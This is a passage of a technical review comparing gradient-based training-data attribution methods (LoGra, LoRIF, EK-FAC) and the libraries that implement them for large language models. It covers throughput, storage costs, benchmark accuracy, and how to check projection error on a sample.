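Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They report that LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC, the only other method they could run at this scale, and used a fifth of the GPU memory.

Throughput is the number of training–query pairs scored per second. Dividing it by the number of queries in a batch gives the number of training texts each method processes per second. The last row below assumes 512-token texts, which makes 1.95 million texts in total.

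| | EK-FAC, 4 queries | LoGra, 4 queries | LoGra, 256 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,599.6 | 79,003.9 |
| Training texts per second | 3.05 | 400 | 309 |
| GPU memory | 75 GB | 14 GB | 15 GB |
| Hours per pass over the data | 178 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

When both methods score four queries at a time, LoGra is about 130 times as fast as EK-FAC. The rest of the 6,500-fold gain comes from scoring 256 queries at once. LoGra loads the same stored gradients for four queries as for 256, and the extra dot products take little time. A single query would still take more than an hour.

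EK-FAC can't use such large batches in this test because it recomputes the training gradients, so the model and the full-size query gradients must both fit on the GPU. It therefore needs 64 passes for 256 queries, which accounts for Choe and colleagues' estimate of 11,300 GPU-hours. If Grosse and colleagues' compression of query gradients let all 256 queries share one pass of 178 hours, LoGra's advantage would fall to about 100-fold. That figure is probably a fairer estimate of the gain from storing the gradients.

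LoGra also has to build its index first. At 4,696 tokens per second, indexing a billion tokens takes about 59 GPU-hours, and the index takes up 3.5 TB. EK-FAC stores only 89 GB of curvature statistics, which it collects in two stages, at 1,740 and 419 tokens per second. Running both stages on the full billion tokens would take 823 hours, although a sample of the data may be enough.

The paper is unclear about which layers the efficiency test covered and at what precision, but the 3.5 TB figure helps to settle this. The main text says that the test used half precision, but the appendix says that all the large-model experiments used a format that takes four bytes per number in storage, and the sample code captures only feed-forward layers. With 64 dimensions per side, all 224 linear layers at two bytes per number would take 3.6 TB, which is closer to 3.5 TB than the 3.1 TB that the 96 feed-forward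 layers would take at four bytes.

### What it costs to keep an index

Choe and colleagues quote cloud prices of about $4 an hour for an A100 and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage. At these prices, computing the index costs about $240 and storing it costs about $77 a month. After three months, storage has cost about as much as computing the index, so it may be cheaper to delete a rarely used index and rebuild it when needed.

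Disk space also limited their experiment to a billion tokens. They estimate that with a petabyte of storage, they could have indexed more than 100 billion tokens on the same hardware. By their figures, 100 billion tokens would take 350 TB and about 5,900 GPU-hours.

The 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 would need 52.5 petabytes of storage and nearly 890,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $3.5 million at the same prices. Keeping one pair of vectors per layer would reduce the storage to about 1.6 petabytes, but the gradient pass would cost as much as before.

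### Queries spend most of their time on loading

When Li and colleagues scored 1,000 queries against 233,000 texts with GPT-2 small, LoGra took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Storing each gradient as one pair of vectors reduced the total to 11 seconds, and approximating the curvature with a truncated SVD reduced it to 7 seconds. The 11-second figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 72.7 seconds for the same settings with only 487 queries.

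A builder can therefore estimate the minimum query time by dividing the index size by the loading speed. Choe and colleagues' system loaded about 0.55 to 0.7 GB per second. Reading the same 3.5 TB at the 2.25 GB per second of Li and colleagues' server would take 26 minutes instead of 1.8 hours.

Scoring every training example means reading the whole index in order, so fast sequential reading helps. LogIX, the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra, uses memory-mapped files, which let a program read from disk without making an extra copy in memory. It also loads the next batch of gradients while the GPU scores the current one.

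Once the stored vectors are small enough, computation becomes the bottleneck. In the OLMo budget, reducing f from 128 to 16 with one pair per layer makes the index eight times as large, but queries take 13 times as long. The curvature correction requires rebuilding each gradient at its full projected size and comparing it with 256 directions. This work is proportional to D, which is 64 times as large at f = 16 as at f = 128.

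Approximate search can avoid reading the whole index. Quirke and colleagues' library, Bergson, works with FAISS, a program that organizes vectors so it can find close matches without comparing the query with every vector. The *Bergson Documentation* describes splitting FAISS indexes into several parts for large collections. Approximate search suits a user who wants the top few examples, though it may miss some of the best matches. It doesn't help with tasks that need a score for every example, such as computing an LDS. FAISS also works on ordinary vectors, so LoRIF's pairs would have to be expanded first, which would lose their storage advantage.

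### The gradient pass takes about as long at any projection size

On OLMo-3-7B, the gradient pass took 68 hours with full matrices at f = 360 and 70 hours with pairs of vectors at f = 16, although the second projection has about 500 times as many dimensions. On a model of this size, running the forward and backward passes on every example takes far longer than projecting the gradients, so a smaller projection saves disk space and query time but hardly any indexing time. FactGraSS makes compression much faster, but it shortened the full cache stage by only about 15% on Llama-3.1-8B.

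Projection size affects running time more for small models, because their forward and backward passes are quick. On GPT-2 small, the gradient pass with LoGra took 15 minutes at f = 64 and 23.5 minutes at f = 8, where it had to write 575 GiB to disk. Keeping more vectors and more curvature directions can take even longer. With f = 4, c = 32 and r = 16,384, LoRIF's gradient pass took 59 minutes and its curvature computation took five hours.

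For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, published speeds give a rough range for planning:

| Model and source | GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Choe and colleagues | A100 | 4,696 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Li and colleagues | H200 | at most 9,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues | H200 | 11,800 |

The last figure comes from a short test that scored texts immediately instead of saving their gradients, and it includes the time to fit a K-FAC curvature matrix. The OLMo figure is an upper limit because some examples were shorter than 1,024 tokens. At these speeds, processing a billion tokens takes 24 to 59 GPU-hours.

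Adding GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time. Each group of GPUs can process its own share of the data without communicating with the others, so eight GPUs could ideally finish in 8.5 hours a pass that takes one GPU 68 hours. Quirke and colleagues tested gradient collection on up to 16 A100s with models of up to 12 billion parameters. To avoid wasting time on padding, their library groups texts of similar length and keeps the number of tokens per batch roughly constant.

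Truncating texts reduces the total work, which is partly why Li and colleagues cut the examples for Apertus-70B to 512 tokens. Processing 3.8 million of these examples still took 180 to 195 hours on two GPUs.

Collecting gradients during training also saves time, because training already runs the forward and backward passes. Quirke and colleagues estimate that this adds 17% to the training time. But the model's weights change at each step, so these gradients are not the ones needed to index the finished model.

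If all the queries are known in advance, the system does not need an index. Bergson can compute each training gradient, score it against the queries and discard it, which also makes lossy compression unnecessary. For 1,000 queries and 2.2 million examples, the scores occupy 8.8 GB at four bytes each.

### When slower indexing pays off

A larger projection stored as pairs of vectors takes longer to prepare than a small one stored as full matrices, but it can be faster to query. Li and colleagues calculate when LoRIF makes up the extra time. Let P be a method's preprocessing time and L the time it takes to score a batch of queries. After K batches, the total time is P + KL, and the two methods are equal when

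K = (P_LoRIF − P_LoGra) / (L_LoGra − L_LoRIF)

For OLMo-3-7B, with LoGra at f = 128 and LoRIF at f = 16, the figures are:

| Preprocessing, LoGra | Preprocessing, LoRIF | 1,000 queries, LoGra | 1,000 queries, LoRIF | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 hours | 72 hours | 782.1 s | 469.7 s | 46.1 batches |

LoRIF takes four hours (14,400 seconds) longer to preprocess but saves 312.4 seconds per batch, so its total time becomes lower during the 47th batch, after about 46,000 queries. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, and using the more precise times for the separate preprocessing stages gives about 49 batches.

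Few researchers will run that many queries on one index, so the saving in total time is a weak reason to choose the larger projection. Its better attribution scores and smaller index are stronger reasons, and both apply from the first query. Some users may also care more about the wait for each answer than about the total time.

The formula has no useful break-even point if the new method is slower at both stages. On GPT-2 small, LoRIF's most accurate setting (f = 4, c = 32) is slower at both stages than LoGra at f = 8.

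### Libraries for models of up to 110 billion parameters

Four current libraries can run gradient-based attribution on language models with billions of parameters. LogIX, Bergson and dattri-LLM (Liu and colleagues) can project gradients and store them for later queries. Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC, and recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries.

The libraries also differ in how they use several GPUs. LogIX puts a complete copy of the model on each one, so the model must fit on a single GPU. The other three support sharding, which divides the weights among the GPUs. A model with 110 billion parameters takes 220 GB in half precision, more than the 141 GB on an H200, so it can't run without sharding.

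Liu and colleagues compared the four libraries on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Each run scored 512 Wikipedia texts of 512 tokens on four H200s, using the largest batch size that worked. They used one query for models of up to 32 billion parameters and four for larger ones. A dash means the library ran out of memory or couldn't shard the model.

| Texts per second | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
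|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, 3B | 186 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 64.4 |
| Dot product, 14B | 49.9 | 17.2 | 24.6 | – |
| Dot product, 110B | 6.9 | – | 4.9 | – |
| K-FAC, 3B | 120 | 31.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| K-FAC, 32B | 16.8 | 9.7 | – | – |
| K-FAC, 110B | 5.9 | – | – | – |

They also measured GPU memory with a batch size of one. The 110B figures are estimated totals for four GPUs, and the others are for one GPU.

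| GPU memory in GB | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, 3B | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 19.9 |
| Dot product, 110B | 476 | – | 354 | – |
| K-FAC, 3B | 12.9 | 8.2 | 90.8 | 61.8 |
| K-FAC, 32B | 122.2 | 71.9 | – | – |
| K-FAC, 110B | 476 | – | – | – |

In these tests, dattri-LLM was the fastest library and the only one to run K-FAC on the two largest models. But LogIX needed less memory for K-FAC on models that fit on one GPU, and Bergson needed less for the dot product at 110 billion parameters.

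These results come from the developers of dattri-LLM, and the libraries didn't all do the same work. For K-FAC, dattri-LLM and LogIX first projected the activations and output gradients to 64 dimensions, so each covariance matrix had only 4,096 entries. Bergson and Kronfluence used full-size covariance matrices. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of these has 18,944 rows and columns, and each of the 28 blocks needs three of that size. At four bytes per number, these 84 matrices would take about 121 GB.

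With so few texts, one-time work also takes up a larger share of the total time. With the 7B model, Bergson took about 13 seconds to score the 512 texts with the dot product and 640 seconds with K-FAC. Part of the difference comes from preparing the curvature matrices, which a system does only once, however many texts it scores. For an index of millions of texts, this preparation would add little to the total time.

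The gap was much smaller when Liu and colleagues gave all the libraries the same batch size. They used Pythia-410M on one GPU, with 1,024 texts and one query:

| Seconds | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, projected | 41 | 68 | 39 | – |
| Dot product, full gradients | 45 | out of memory | 53 | 50 |
| K-FAC, full gradients | 134 | out of memory | 194 | 201 |

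For the projected dot product, which is closest to building a simple gradient index, Bergson was slightly faster than dattri-LLM. The model's forward and backward passes take most of the time in that test, so a library can do little to speed it up.

Quirke and colleagues looked for the largest model that Bergson, Kronfluence and the older dattri library could each handle without modification on eight A100s. They did not include dattri-LLM. For the dot product, Bergson reached 72 billion parameters, Kronfluence 32 billion and dattri 1.5 billion. For EK-FAC, both Bergson and Kronfluence reached 14 billion.

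In Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Kronfluence ran out of memory with EK-FAC at 7 billion parameters, and Bergson did at 14 billion. Their four H200s had a total of 564 GB of memory, not much less than the 640 GB of eight A100s. Differences in setup may partly explain the conflicting results. Quirke and colleagues found that Kronfluence's sharding function failed on models with frozen weights, so they used a different one. It therefore makes sense to time a few hundred examples with the intended model, projection and hardware before choosing a library.

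## Checking the rankings against dense projection and full gradients

A small, fast index can still rank the wrong texts first. To measure how much compression harms the rankings, a builder can compare two-sided projection with dense projection of the same size, projected gradients with full gradients, or one compressed ranking with another. Published tests provide little evidence on the first comparison and more on the other two.

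### Two-sided against dense projection

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with TRAK's dense projection on two image classifiers, a three-layer network trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Every method used only the final model, and LoGra kept up to 128 dimensions on each side.

Their removal test, which they call a brittleness test, checks whether a method finds the training examples that a prediction depends on. They chose 100 test images that models from five training runs all classified correctly. For each image, they removed the training examples a method ranked highest, retrained with three random seeds, and checked whether the model misclassified the image on average. A better method changes more predictions with the same number of removals. They also measured LDS with 100 random halves of the data, training 10 models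 on each half for FashionMNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10 to average out training randomness.

LoGra did clearly better than TRAK and slightly worse than EK-FAC. But this doesn't show that two-sided projection is as accurate as dense projection, because LoGra kept more values than TRAK. With 128 dimensions on each side, LoGra keeps 16,384 values for each large layer. TRAK projects all the layers into a single vector, and the size of its projection matrix limits how long that vector can be. Choe and colleagues name the larger dimension as one reason for LoGra's advantage. The methods also handle curvature differently, since TRAK inverts one matrix for the whole model and LoGra inverts one per layer. Choe and colleagues left TRAK out of their GPT-2 test because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

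*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) compared several ways of compressing gradients to find mislabelled training data. The experiments flipped 20% of the labels in sets of short texts and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on them with LoRA adapters. Averaged over four datasets with rank-2 adapters, the detection score was 0.834 for a dense Gaussian projection, 0.840 for a projection onto principal components, 0.836 for a random mask and 0.809 for uncompressed gradients. Scores on some datasets varied by more than 0.1 between runs, so these differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. The comparison didn't include a random two-sided projection.

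Quirke and colleagues' library offers both TRAK-style and two-sided projection, but their paper doesn't compare the two on a language model, and neither do the papers by Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. The closest evidence is Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which tested FactGraSS, a method that masks both sides and then applies a single unfactored projection. FactGraSS matched LoGra at 4,096 values per layer.

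A direct test would be practical on a small model. For a 768 by 768 layer of GPT-2, a dense projection to 1,024 values needs a matrix of 604 million numbers, or 2.4 GB at four bytes each. We can predict from theory that the two-sided version would have larger errors whenever a few directions dominate the gradients, but not how much this would change a ranking.

### Projected against full gradients

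The LDS results of Li and colleagues for GPT-2 small show how the accuracy of projected gradients depends on their size. EK-FAC, which recomputes full gradients, provides the comparison:

| Method | Values for a 768 by 3,072 layer | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra, f = 32 | 2,304 | 0.137 |
| LoGra, f = 16 | 9,216 | 0.214 |
| LoGra, f = 8 | 36,864 | 0.312 |
| Full projected matrices, truncated curvature, f = 4 | 147,456 | 0.388 |
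| EK-FAC, no projection | 2.4 million | 0.394 |

At f = 32, LoGra reaches about a third of EK-FAC's score, and at f = 8 it reaches about four fifths. The difference between the last two rows is well within the confidence intervals of about ±0.012, so a projection that keeps one value for every 16 weights can match full gradients on this test. That projection needs a 2.2 TiB index for 233,000 texts. EK-FAC stores only 2 GiB of statistics, but it took 20 hours to score 487 queries, which LoGra scored in three and a half minutes at f = 8.

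Projection may not account for the whole gap. EK-FAC also approximates the curvature differently, and LoGra's damping changes with f because λ is a fixed fraction of the average eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to the total squared norm of the training gradients, which a random projection roughly preserves, so with fewer dimensions the average eigenvalue grows in proportion to f². Going from f = 32 to f = 8 cuts λ to a sixteenth. Strong damping moves the scores towards plain dot products, which do poorly here, so some of LoGra's improvement at smaller f could come from weaker damping. A fairer comparison would tune λ separately at each size.

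Quirke and colleagues also compared a projected method with full gradients on GPT-2. EK-FAC, which uses full gradients, had an LDS of 0.257, and TrackStar, which projects them to 1,024 values per layer, had 0.184, each with an interval of ±0.015. TrackStar also rescales and normalizes its gradients, so the difference can't be attributed to projection alone here either.

Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC with and without a two-sided projection to 64 dimensions per side. They tested both versions the same way they tested coordinate masks, by removing 50 of the 512 training texts one at a time. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and measured changes in loss, averaged over 64 queries, so they can't be compared with the LDS values above.

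| Model | f in a square layer | Projected | Full | Time, projected | Time, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.699 | 0.664 | 15 s | 17 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 50 s | 447 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64 | 0.303 | 0.402 | 126 s | 3,444 s |

Projection made little difference on the two smaller models but reduced the correlation by a quarter on OLMo-3-7B. A plausible explanation is that the number of dimensions stayed at 64 while the layers got wider, so the largest model lost the most information. However, the three models differ in many other ways.

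The higher score for projected gradients on GPT-2 is probably noise. The test used one training seed per model and the same 50 removed texts for every query. The full EK-FAC in Quirke and colleagues' library scored 0.681 in the same test, so two implementations of the same method differed by half as much as the projected and full versions did.

The small training set also makes this an easy test. The gradients of 512 texts span at most 512 directions, while the projection keeps 4,096 values per layer. For an index of millions of texts, the projection would have to keep far more directions distinct.

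EK-FAC's own errors may also hide some of the damage from compression. In Liu and colleagues' test on GPT-2, AdamW-influence scored 0.845 with full gradients, well above EK-FAC, but 0.762 with masks of 8,192 entries per layer and 0.680 with masks of 512. The larger masks cut the running time from 19 minutes to 28 seconds. Masks compress gradients differently from two-sided projection, but the result suggests that small compression errors matter more when the uncompressed scores are good.

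### Two compressed rankings of the same data

Li and colleagues compared the top-ranked training example from LoRIF and LoGra for 1,000 queries on each of two large models. The two methods agreed for 26.7% of queries on OLMo-3-7B and 31.7% on Apertus-70B. With 2.2 million and 3.8 million examples to choose from, they would almost never agree by chance. Still, someone who reads only the top result would usually see a different text from each method.

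Low-rank storage isn't the only possible cause. LoRIF's projection had 64 times as many dimensions as LoGra's on both models, and LoRIF also truncates the curvature. Even two indexes with identical settings would sometimes disagree if they used different random matrices. Suppose the best two texts for a query have exact scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and projection adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each. One index then puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two independent indexes disagree 36% of the time. This disagreement is harmless if the texts are near copies.

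To see which results were more useful, Li and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each top example's relevance to the query from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

| | OLMo, LoRIF | OLMo, LoGra | Apertus, LoRIF | Apertus, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| Rated 1 | 17.8% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 39.1% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
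| Judged the better result | 35.1% | 8.0% | 40.8% | 9.1% |

With 1,000 queries, the sampling error in these percentages is about three points either way, so LoRIF's lead is not due to chance. For one query about a group of matrices, LoGra's top example was a refusal to look up Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password, while LoRIF's was a problem about similar matrices. Even with LoRIF, about one in six top results was completely irrelevant.

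Li and colleagues also checked LoRIF and LoGra by retraining GPT-2 small on 1,024 texts. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the texts and 50 models that each left out one text, 2,550 in total. Models with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so they differed only in the missing text. They averaged the changes in loss over the seeds and compared them with the influence scores. The mean rank correlation over 487 queries was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGra (0.353 to 0.377).

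LoRIF's advantage is small but clear for these 50 removed texts. The intervals account for the choice of queries but not the choice of texts, so they understate the uncertainty about how the methods would do on other texts.

In a final experiment, Li and colleagues took each of ten queries and deleted the group of texts with the highest or lowest scores from the full set of 232,585. They then retrained with three seeds and measured the query's perplexity, which rises as the model predicts the query less well. The table shows the change in perplexity compared with training on all the texts. The last column is LoRIF's change minus LoGra's, with a 95% interval.

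| Texts removed | LoRIF | LoGra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Top 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | +0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| Top 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | +0.24 (−0.06 to 0.58) |
| Top 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | +0.40 (0.02 to 0.86) |
| Bottom 128 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| Bottom 1% | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.02) |
| Bottom 10% | −2.65 | −2.50 | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08) |
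| Bottom 25% | −4.25 | −4.14 | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.06) |

The methods give nearly the same results here. Even where the intervals exclude zero, the difference between them is small compared with the effect of the removal. Choosing a large group to remove takes less precision than picking a single top result.

Deleting data also shortens training, which accounts for part of the rise in perplexity after removing the top texts but can't easily explain the fall after removing the bottom ones. The bottom texts apparently made the model worse at the query, as their negative scores predicted.

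### What the tests leave out

LDS values from different experiments are hard to compare. EK-FAC scored 0.394 in Li and colleagues' test and 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues', although both used GPT-2 and WikiText. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues averaged five models for each subset of the data, which removes some of the random variation from individual training runs that EK-FAC cannot predict.

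Full gradients don't guarantee good scores either. In Quirke and colleagues' test, MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached an LDS of 0.983. A compressed ranking that reproduced EK-FAC's exactly would still be far below that. LDS also depends on the scores of all the training texts, so a method can have a high LDS and still rank the wrong text first.

The tail-patch score evaluates only the top of the ranking, but it favours gradient methods because they estimate something close to the effect of one small training step. This makes it good at detecting when a projection has distorted the gradients. Across the methods and settings that Li and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small, tail-patch scores closely tracked LDS, except for representation similarity, which compares the model's internal vectors for the last token of each text rather than gradients.

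On OLMo-3-7B, the same method shows why relevance is a poor substitute for influence:

| Method | Judged relevance | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGra | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

Representation similarity found more relevant texts than LoGra did, but training on them helped the model much less. The judge also saw only the top result and only the first 2,000 characters of each text, and a language model may be biased as a judge. For factual questions, Quirke and colleagues provide a synthetic dataset in which the texts that imply each answer are known, so a builder can measure relevance, though not influence, without a judge by counting how many of those texts a method retrieves.

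### Outliers with large gradients

Irrelevant texts can rank at the top even without compression. Choe and colleagues found that ordinary influence functions often rank outliers with very large gradients first. The score is proportional to the length of the training gradient, so a text whose gradient is 20 times longer than usual can outrank relevant texts for many queries.

They corrected for this with ℓ-RelatIF, a variant of influence functions that uses a text's self-influence, meaning its influence score when the text is also the query. The corrected score is

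qᵀH⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g)

Making g ten times longer multiplies the numerator and denominator by ten, so the score stays the same. For example, let H be the identity matrix and the query gradient be (1, 0). The ordinary score is 0.9 for a relevant text with gradient (0.9, 0.1) and 3 for an outlier with gradient (3, 20). After the correction, the relevant text scores 0.99 and the outlier 0.15.

The correction needs one extra number per text, or about 9 MB for 2.2 million texts. If each layer has its own curvature matrix, the system sums the self-influence values over the layers before taking the square root. It computes these values from projected gradients, so they have errors too. Overestimating a text's self-influence by 25% lowers its corrected score by 11%.

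Dividing by self-influence suits a list of examples for people to read, but it is less suitable for predicting the effect of removing texts. A large gradient can mean that a text had a large effect, and the division removes that information.

On OLMo-3-7B, Li and colleagues found that LoRIF and LoGra both ranked the same training text first for many queries on sensitive subjects as different as verbal abuse and consumer law. In the text, a user asks for a hateful monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reuses this pattern. That would be a valuable finding for a safety audit, but an unusually large gradient could also produce these rankings. Checking the text's self-influence would be a quick first step, and retraining without it and similar texts would be a stronger test.

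The query can also cause the problem. Choe and colleagues had Pythia-1.4B complete a sentence about the American healthcare system, and its answer ended in a garbled web address. Two of the three top-ranked texts were lists of image links. Choe and colleagues suspect that the address dominated the query gradient. One could test this by leaving the address tokens out of the query's loss and searching again.

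### Checking an index on a small sample

Exact scores are affordable for a small sample, so a builder can measure the projection error before indexing the whole dataset:

1. Choose about 1,000 training texts and 50 queries. Include texts that a rough first index ranks highly, since the order of texts with scores near zero hardly matters.
2. Score every pair with full gradients.
3. Score the same pairs with projected gradients. Compare the two rankings by their rank correlation and by how many of each query's top ten texts they share.
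4. Repeat with several new sets of random matrices.
5. Increase the number of dimensions and repeat until the rankings settle.

For plain dot products, the full-gradient scores come directly from the token factors. With a curvature correction, the matrix GᵀG + λI seems to rule out an exact calculation, because it has as many rows as the layer has weights. But if the N rows of G are the sample's training gradients, then

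G(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹q = (GGᵀ + λI)⁻¹Gq

The identity holds because (GGᵀ + λI)G and G(GᵀG + λI) both equal GGᵀG + λG. Its left side is the list of influence scores for all N texts. Its right side can be computed from only the dot products between training texts, GGᵀ, and between the training texts and the query, Gq. For 1,000 texts, the matrix to invert is 1,000 by 1,000. Li and colleagues used an exact calculation of this kind for LoGra's projected gradients in their experiment with 1,024 texts.

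If two training texts have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), the query gradient is (0, 1) and λ = 1, then the texts' dot products with the query are 0 and 1. GGᵀ + λI has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying its inverse by the vector of dot products gives scores of −0.2 and 0.4. The usual formula gives the same scores. The first text gets a negative score despite its zero dot product because its gradient overlaps with that of the second.

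The projected scores should use the same sample for their curvature and the same value of λ, with projection matrices that preserve the average squared norm. Otherwise the comparison mixes projection error with a change in damping. The curvature of 1,000 texts is also simpler than the curvature of a full dataset, so a good result on the sample is necessary but doesn't prove that the full index will be accurate.

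When a sample is too large to score exactly, a builder can still estimate the projection error by comparing the scores from different sets of random matrices. Suppose that each projected score is the exact score plus an independent random error. If S is the variance of the exact scores across texts and E is the variance of the errors, the scores from two projections correlate with each other at S/(S + E), and each set correlates with the exact scores at √(S/(S + E)). If two sets of projected scores correlate at 0.81, each therefore correlates with the exact scores at about 0.9.

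This shortcut applies to ordinary correlation between plain dot products. It does not detect errors shared by every set of matrices, such as the part of each gradient that low-rank storage discards or the bias from inverting a projected curvature matrix. If an index stores pairs of vectors, its scores therefore still need to be compared with exact scores, and they should be computed from the stored vectors rather than the full projected matrices.

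New matrices are also important when rescoring the texts taken from the rough first index. Some of these texts rank highly there only because random error raised their scores, and using the same matrices again would repeat that error.

At the indexing speeds measured for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a pass over 1,000 texts of 512 tokens takes one or two minutes, and one pass can apply several projections. Doubling the dimensions on each side quadruples D, so a few sizes cover a wide range of D. A builder can stop when moving to the next size changes the top ten too little to matter for the intended use. On GPT-2 small, LDS was still rising at f = 4, so the rankings may keep changing up to the largest practical size. In that case, a builder can rerank each query's top few hundred texts with full gradients.
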